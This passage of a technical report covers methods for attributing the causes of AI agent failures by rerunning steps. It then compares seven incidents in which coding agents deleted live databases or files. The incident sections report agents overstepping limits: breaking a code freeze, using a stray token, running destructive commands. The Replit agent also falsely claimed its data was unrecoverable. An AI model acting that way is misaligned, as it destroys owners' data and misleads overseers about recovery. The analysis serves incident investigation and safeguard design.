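On about one run in ten, the tool call's number is above 0.9, so the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. If the retrieval is 1, the tool call is 0 and the outcome is 0.5. Resampling the retrieval while keeping the tool call's number the same may change the retrieval to 0, but the tool call then becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's effect is exactly zero, the same as an idle step's, although its direct effect is still −0.25.

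The direct and indirect effects cancel here because the two parts of the outcome have equal weight. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case, and the exact zeros disappeared at the other weights tested. Nobody knows how common such cancellations are in real systems. They could plausibly occur when one step has two opposing effects, such as when a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also triggers a warning in a later check.

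#### Two rules, two answers

Mahale applied both rules to 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time. In 52 runs, the retrieval had the largest effect with reused numbers, so the two rules gave different results. In the other eight, the tool call had probably reversed the retrieval, which would have given the retrieval a score of zero.

Both rules are valid, but they serve different purposes. Shah's rule finds the last point at which a different decision could still have changed the outcome, which helps in deciding where to put a final check. Mahale's rule finds the step at which the agent's choice itself changed the outcome, which is usually the better place for a repair. A report should state which of these it identifies.

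Reusing random numbers is hard with a language model, even one the investigator controls. The software in effect divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then picks the token whose segment contains the random number. If an edit makes a token near the start of the line slightly more probable, the later boundaries move, and the same number may fall on a different token.

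Mahale simulated this with 32 tokens and an edit that shifted 18% of the probability. Reusing the number gave the same token 41% of the time. A method that compares the two sets of probabilities raised this to 82%, the highest rate possible. With 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, the rate from reusing the number fell as low as 0.4%, while the comparison method stayed at 82%. But the comparison method requires the probabilities from the original run, and Mahale hasn't tested it on a language model.

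Where reuse isn't possible, I think the best substitute is to compare neighbouring steps. The chain's outcome averages 0.5 before the retrieval, 0.95 once the retrieval has produced a 1, and 1 once the tool call has copied it. The retrieval therefore accounts for 0.45 of the rise, the tool call for 0.05 and the idle steps for none. In the refund table, the only large change comes between steps 3 and 4, once the case note exists. This method gives a wider interval, since each result is the difference between two estimates.

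### Steps that fail only together

Some losses happen only when two steps fail. Suppose the refund agent writes the wrong amount, and a second agent that should catch the error misses it. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss, so testing each step separately assigns full responsibility to each, and the shares add up to 200%.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the effect among the steps. The investigator adds the recorded actions one at a time, notes how much each raises the chance of the bad outcome, and averages the results over every possible order.

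Shah tested this on an artificial chain in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both fail. A third step is irrelevant. Shah's figures imply that each of the two steps fails 30% of the time when resampled:

| Steps held to their recorded failures | Chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The step added first raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30, contributing 0.21. The step added second raises it from 0.30 to 1.00, contributing 0.70. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each has a share of (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1.00. Shah's program, which estimates the shares from a sample of orders, gave 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

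A run with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 steps give more than a million. Sampling makes the calculation possible, but it still takes a lot of computation. Some combinations are also unrealistic because they force the agent to repeat a recorded action after its history has changed. Most investigations only need shares for the two or three steps that seem to have failed together.

Evidence from real agents is limited. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for improving harnesses, injected faults into agents' runs. Single faults turned 35.7% of the runs into failures, but the rate varied widely by type of fault. It was 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop and 0.4% for shortening the context. Pairs of faults turned 81.0% of the runs into failures. That alone doesn't show that the faults interacted, because two independent faults that each ruin half of all runs would together ruin 75%.

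### Tests on real agents

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest body of results in *DoVer*. They modified Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent plans and instructs other agents, to save its state at every step. A language model divided each failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the attempt to carry it out. For each trial, the model suggested which step was faulty and wrote a corrected plan or instruction. They then reran the system from that step three times with the correction. They repeated the experiment with a second system, which solves maths problems.

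A suspected cause counted as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents carried out the correction but made little or no progress.

| Tasks | Trials edited | Reruns that succeeded | Cause validated | Cause refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| Mixed tasks from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
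| Easiest tasks from GAIA | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| Maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In the remaining trials, the agents made some progress but didn't succeed often enough. Many trials were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the correction. In one, the lead agent told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers added a tool for this and improved PDF handling, the method repaired three runs that had been inconclusive. An investigator should check that the agent followed the edit before counting a failed rerun as evidence against the suspected cause.

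Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run, which is a problem for any method that must name a single decisive step.

The main weakness is the lack of unedited reruns to compare these success rates with. Magentic-One solved 19 of the 45 easiest tasks on its first attempt, so it might have solved some of the other 26 on a second attempt without help. Three reruns are also very few. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time regardless of the edit, a useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three test 22% of the time.

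*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even easier test. It generates three corrected versions of each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But the method executed the changed runs only for programming problems. For maths, web research and medical browsing, it predicted whether they would have succeeded.

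On the programming problems, the method repaired 201 of 488 failures (41.2%). The published counts don't add up, though, because they list 523 successes and 488 failures among only 947 problems. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying any faulty step. So a successful repair is weak evidence that the method has found the cause.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is better controlled. It studies silent failures, in which an agent finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. Its method identifies a suspect step, adds a correction designed for that diagnosis, reruns the agent, and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. On all four benchmarks, the method located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT*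 also tested placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step, though at a different temperature from the main reruns.

*AgenTracer* uses reruns to produce training data. It replaces actions in failed runs with correct ones to find the decisive step, and injects faults into successful runs. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the researchers used to train a small model to find errors by reading logs. Mahale points out that the replacement actions come from a model that has seen the correct solution. Reruns with these actions can show that a correct action would have helped, but not that the agent was likely to take it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report *Who&When Pro*'s objection that regenerating a whole run can change the steps before the edit.

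A repair can work even if it isn't made at the step where things went wrong. In the refund case, telling the agent to recheck the count just before it pays would probably prevent the loss, even though the error was in the earlier case note. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by whether the suggested change works, acknowledges this limit.

The studies of real agents show that changing one step can rescue a substantial share of failed runs, but most of these studies use loose tests of what caused the failure. Shah and Mahale each use a much more careful method, but validated it only on artificial chains where they already knew the answer. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but had no suitable one available. An investigator who wants to use either method on a real incident should first test it on a run with a deliberately planted error.

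### Cost and safety

The cost is roughly proportional to the number of suspect steps, multiplied by the number of reruns per step and the length of the run still to complete. Testing one edit at each of five steps, with 100 edited reruns and 100 controls for each, takes 1,000 partial runs. Testing every step of a long run this way would rarely be worth the money.

To narrow the list of steps quickly, the investigator can resample the middle step of the run a few dozen times. If nearly every rerun fails, the agent was probably bound to fail before that point, so the next test should be in the first half. If many succeed, it should be in the second half. Halving the range each time takes about seven batches of reruns for a 100-step run. The search can go wrong if the agent recovered from one error and then made another, so it should only be used to choose which steps to investigate.

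Tools with real effects have no place in a rerun. Causal Agent Replay uses simulated tools, and Mahale would require every tool's developer to declare one of four classes:

| Class | Example | In a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Reading a policy | Safe to run if the data is unchanged |
| Idempotent (repeating it has no further effect) | Setting an order's status to "returned" | Run in a test copy |
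| Reversible | Saving a draft email | Run in a test copy, and reset between reruns |
| Unsafe | Paying a customer | Simulate it, or refuse and record the refusal |

Refusals need to be recorded. If the rerun software silently drops every run that reaches a payment, the agent will look much safer in the remaining runs than it is.

The test copy, or sandbox, also needs its own credentials, because an investigator studying the PocketOS deletion would give the agent hundreds of chances to repeat it. The sandbox token should resemble the original but work only on the copy, and the sandbox should have no connection to the live service.

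### Wording a causal finding

An investigator reporting a causal finding should state what they changed, what happened with and without the change, and which system the results apply to. They should also separate the general effect of the change from the claim about this particular run.

The refund figures support a limited claim about the particular run. Of every 100 runs from this state, 70 overpay with the old layout and 20 with the new one. Even if all 20 are among the 70, the new layout would prevent the other 50 overpayments. So if a run overpaid with the old layout, the chance that the new layout would have prevented the overpayment is at least 50/70, or 71%. Allowing for sampling error lowers this minimum to about 57%.

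The finding might read:

> We restored the run to its state before step 3 and let the agent continue 100 times without changes. It overpaid the customer in 70 of these reruns. We then moved the count of returned units to the top of the return record, changed nothing else, and ran it another 100 times. The agent overpaid in 20 of these reruns, a reduction of 50 percentage points (95% interval: 37 to 61). We conclude that the position of the count contributed to the overpayment, and that this run would probably have ended in the correct refund with the count at the top. Other factors also contributed, since the agent still overpaid in 20 reruns. We used the model version, instructions and settings recorded in the log, and a simulated payment service, so these results may not apply to other versions of the agent. We did not test whether a lower approval limit would have prevented the loss.

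## Comparing incidents on one tree

Rerunning a step can explain why an agent deleted a database, but a company choosing between safeguards also needs to know which ones would have helped in other incidents. An investigator can put several incidents on the same event tree and record which branch each one took. Each branch is then labeled with a count of incidents instead of a probability.

The incidents must be similar enough for the same headings to fit. This comparison covers cases in which a coding agent reportedly deleted data or infrastructure that its owner wanted to keep. The analyst should define the headings before sorting any cases, because it is tempting to adjust a definition to fit a case that is hard to classify.

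| Heading | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Agent leaves its task | Agent chose an action outside its task or against its instructions (an accident during assigned work doesn't count) |
| Broad permission available | Agent had enough access to destroy more than the task required |
| Destructive command issued | Agent sent a command or ran a script that deleted the data, whatever effect it expected |
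| Check before execution | Something other than the agent's own judgement examined the deletion and could have refused it |
| Recovery possible | Somebody got back all or most of the data |

"Unknown" is an allowed entry under every heading. Without it, an analyst will tend to write "no" wherever an account doesn't mention something.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

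Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but the freeze was only an instruction and Replit had no way to enforce it. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, quotes his complaint that the agent broke a freeze again on 20 July. The app also used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised.

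SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. In The Register's report, Lemkin mentions eleven such warnings just after a description of the agent filling a database with fictional people, so the warnings may have been about the fictional people instead. Either way, the freeze is enough for a "yes" under the first heading.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback couldn't restore it. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent got this wrong because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

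The entry under recovery is therefore "yes", but SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. An analyst should base this entry on an attempt to restore the data, never on what the agent says. A company drawing a tree for its own agents could add the heading "somebody attempts recovery", since data that nobody tries to restore stays lost.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts (Fortune, 2025). The deletion itself is better supported, since *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's behaviour "unacceptable" and began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

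### The Opus 5 database

The evidence for the second case is one Reddit user's post. Antipov (2026) retells it most fully in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"). The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent wiped the database within about ten minutes.

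The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. This may require a shadow database, a scratch copy in which Prisma replays the recorded changes. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

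Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of changes, so it did not recreate two newer tables. Backups helped only partly, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the live environment with a test one. This is an assumption, because the agent may have known that the database was live but not that the command would wipe it.

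Two users reported the same mistake on the support forum of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, and yousefnijim, in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, describe passing a live database's address to the same command. It isn't clear whether agents were involved. If people also make this mistake themselves, a safer default in Prisma would protect more databases than a change to any one agent.

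### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old test folder, and the agent deleted 48,218 live files along with it.

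The test folder contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written its own deletion script with a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Windows treats junctions differently, so the script followed them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the test folder.

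The script also destroyed the project's local Git history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that Claude Code's undo feature doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that there is no firm information on how much the developer recovered.

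All of these articles retell one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, so they count as a single source.

### A test that deleted a home directory

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, wanted a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude tested it. The test checked whether the script would recognise Guillemot's home directory as too dangerous to delete, and the script did. The test's cleanup step then deleted the directory named in a variable, which was still set to the home directory.

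Guillemot stopped the process too late to save his data, but he recovered most of it from version control, session logs and other sources. Claude Code had switched from the Fable model to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8 during the work because it classified the script as risky. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have detected the reused variable. An investigator with the saved state could test this guess by rerunning the step with each model.

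### Seven cases in one table

The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and the disruption attributed to Kiro fit the same headings.

| Incident | Left its task? | Broad permission? | Destructive command? | Check before execution | Recovered? | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Owner's posts, and a response from Replit's chief executive |
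| Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Yes (presumptive) | Unknown | Unknown | Anonymous sources, and Amazon's reply |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | One person's accounts |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, eventually | One person's post |
| Opus 5 database, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | None | Mostly | One person's post |
| Home directory, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Bypassed | Mostly | One person's account |
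| 48,000 files, September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Failed | Unknown | One person's post, since deleted |

The first column is "unknown" for DataTalks.Club because its owner had asked to see a list before any deletion, and his accounts differ on whether the agent waited for an answer.

### What recurs

All seven agents had broad permissions, and all seven apparently issued a destructive command. The analyst chose the cases because something had been deleted, and an agent can't delete data without access and a command, so these two columns were bound to be almost all "yes". They can't show that agents with broad permissions cause more losses than others.

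The first column is more informative because either answer was possible. Of the seven agents, two left their tasks, three did not, and two are unknown, so between two and four left their tasks. In at least three cases, the agent destroyed the data while doing the work it had been given.

Somebody who charted only PocketOS or Replit might conclude that the main problem was agents exceeding their instructions. The pooled cases also show a limit of the numerical tree for staging tasks, where a run that stays within its assigned resources ends in "no harm". If an agent is assigned a live database to repair, that branch has to continue through the later headings.

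The commands differ in how easily a reader can see their effects. Docker describes another case where Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item is the user's whole home directory, and a careful reader could have caught it. `prisma migrate diff` looks like a comparison, and to spot the danger a reader would have to know what a shadow database is and recognise the address. In the two cases with a deletion script or test, the danger depended on where a folder pointed and what a variable held, which a reader could not see from the command alone.

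Four of the incidents had no working check. In the other two with a known entry, the agent had written the check itself. One check looked for the wrong kind of pointer. The other gave the right answer, but the step that deleted the files didn't use its result. Together, these two cases suggest adding a check outside the agent's code, such as a limit on the number of deletions. A chart of the 48,000-file case alone would suggest adding junctions to the list of things the script looks for. In that case, the test folder held 7,332 files, so a limit of 8,000 deletions would have saved at least 40,000 of the live files.

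### The change that stops the most sequences

The analyst can now take each possible change and follow it through all seven cases.

| Change | Would have stopped | Might have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays within its task | Replit, PocketOS | DataTalks.Club, Kiro | Opus 5 database, home directory, 48,000 files |
| Agent has no access that can destroy live data | All except Kiro | Kiro | |
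| A person must confirm a list of what will be deleted | | All seven | |
| Owner keeps a tested backup that the agent can't reach | | | All seven, though it would have limited the damage |

Limiting access stops the most sequences, and it works by a fixed rule. It is less certain that this would have stopped the Kiro incident, because Kiro's task may have required permission to replace the environment.

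This "single change" differs from case to case. SaaStr needed a separate live database, PocketOS a narrower token, and DataTalks.Club an account that couldn't delete the course platform. The Opus 5 agent could have worked on a copy of the database, leaving a person to apply the repair. The agents in the two file cases could have run under an account with write access only to a test folder. The limit must also cover any credential the agent might find, since the PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file.

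Keeping backups doesn't prevent deletions, but it may be the cheapest of the four changes to make everywhere. It also protects against losses that agents don't cause. The owners recovered all or most of their data in five of the seven cases, often by luck or with help from the provider.

### Why the counts are not probabilities

Four of the seven incidents (57%) had no check before execution. Nobody has counted the runs in which agents had the same access and did no harm, so this figure can't be used to estimate the share of deletions caused by a missing check, or the chance that an agent without a check will delete something.

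The missing runs can reverse a conclusion. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs and 100 of these end in a deletion, 80 without a check and 20 with one. These invented figures show how the risk depends on how common checks are:

| Share of all runs without a check | Deletions per 100,000 runs without a check | Deletions per 100,000 runs with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | 200 |
| 20% | 400 | 25 |

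In the first row, runs with a check end in a deletion more than twice as often as runs without one, perhaps because people add checks to dangerous work. In the second row, they do so one-sixteenth as often. The 100 incidents are the same in both rows, so the analyst cannot determine which row is true by studying the incidents alone.

The conclusion about limiting access doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns what each agent could have done in these seven cases. The table can't show how many future losses this change would prevent.

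The 48,000-file case is unusual because it includes ten jobs that went smoothly. One failure in 11 jobs would give a rate of 9%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 41%. Even that range means little, because the jobs were different and the first ten became public only because the eleventh failed.

Reports are also a biased sample of failures. Developers who quickly restore everything from a backup have little reason to post about it, and nobody can report a deletion they haven't noticed. The Replit, Opus 5 and 48,000-file stories all included a quotable admission by the agent, which probably helped them spread. The table is therefore weak evidence that agents usually admit what they did or that most data is recovered.

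### Finding some of the missing runs

A company can recover part of the missing count from its own logs by recording near misses, which are runs that reached a dangerous branch and ended without harm. If its agents sent 42 destructive calls in a year and a permission rule blocked 40, the rule stopped 95% of them. Public reports would have included at most the other two. The company can go back one more branch by counting the runs in which an agent had access to live data and sent no destructive call.

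Incident databases supply additional failures, and sometimes near misses. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported. A variant needn't have appeared anywhere else, so the database could include less dramatic cases. Because of the grouping, the number of entries is not the number of events.

Analysts need to check database summaries against the accounts they are based on. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent deleted "all backups". An analyst who relied on this summary would probably enter "no" under recovery, although the data was eventually recovered. One of the three reports collected for the Opus 5 case dates it to early August, but Antipov published his article on 30 July. All three describe the same event, so an analyst who counted reports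 would count it three times.

Some lists are much larger, such as Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits from a high number, and the total doesn't show how many cases had a check or a backup. An analyst can use such a list to find the people who reported each loss, then add only the cases whose original accounts fill in most of the headings.

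Some leads have too little detail for this comparison. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that it deleted a whole project folder. A staff member apologised and passed the complaint on, which confirms that Google received it. Until there is a log, or at least an account of what access the agent had and whether the files were recovered, most of this incident's row would read "unknown".
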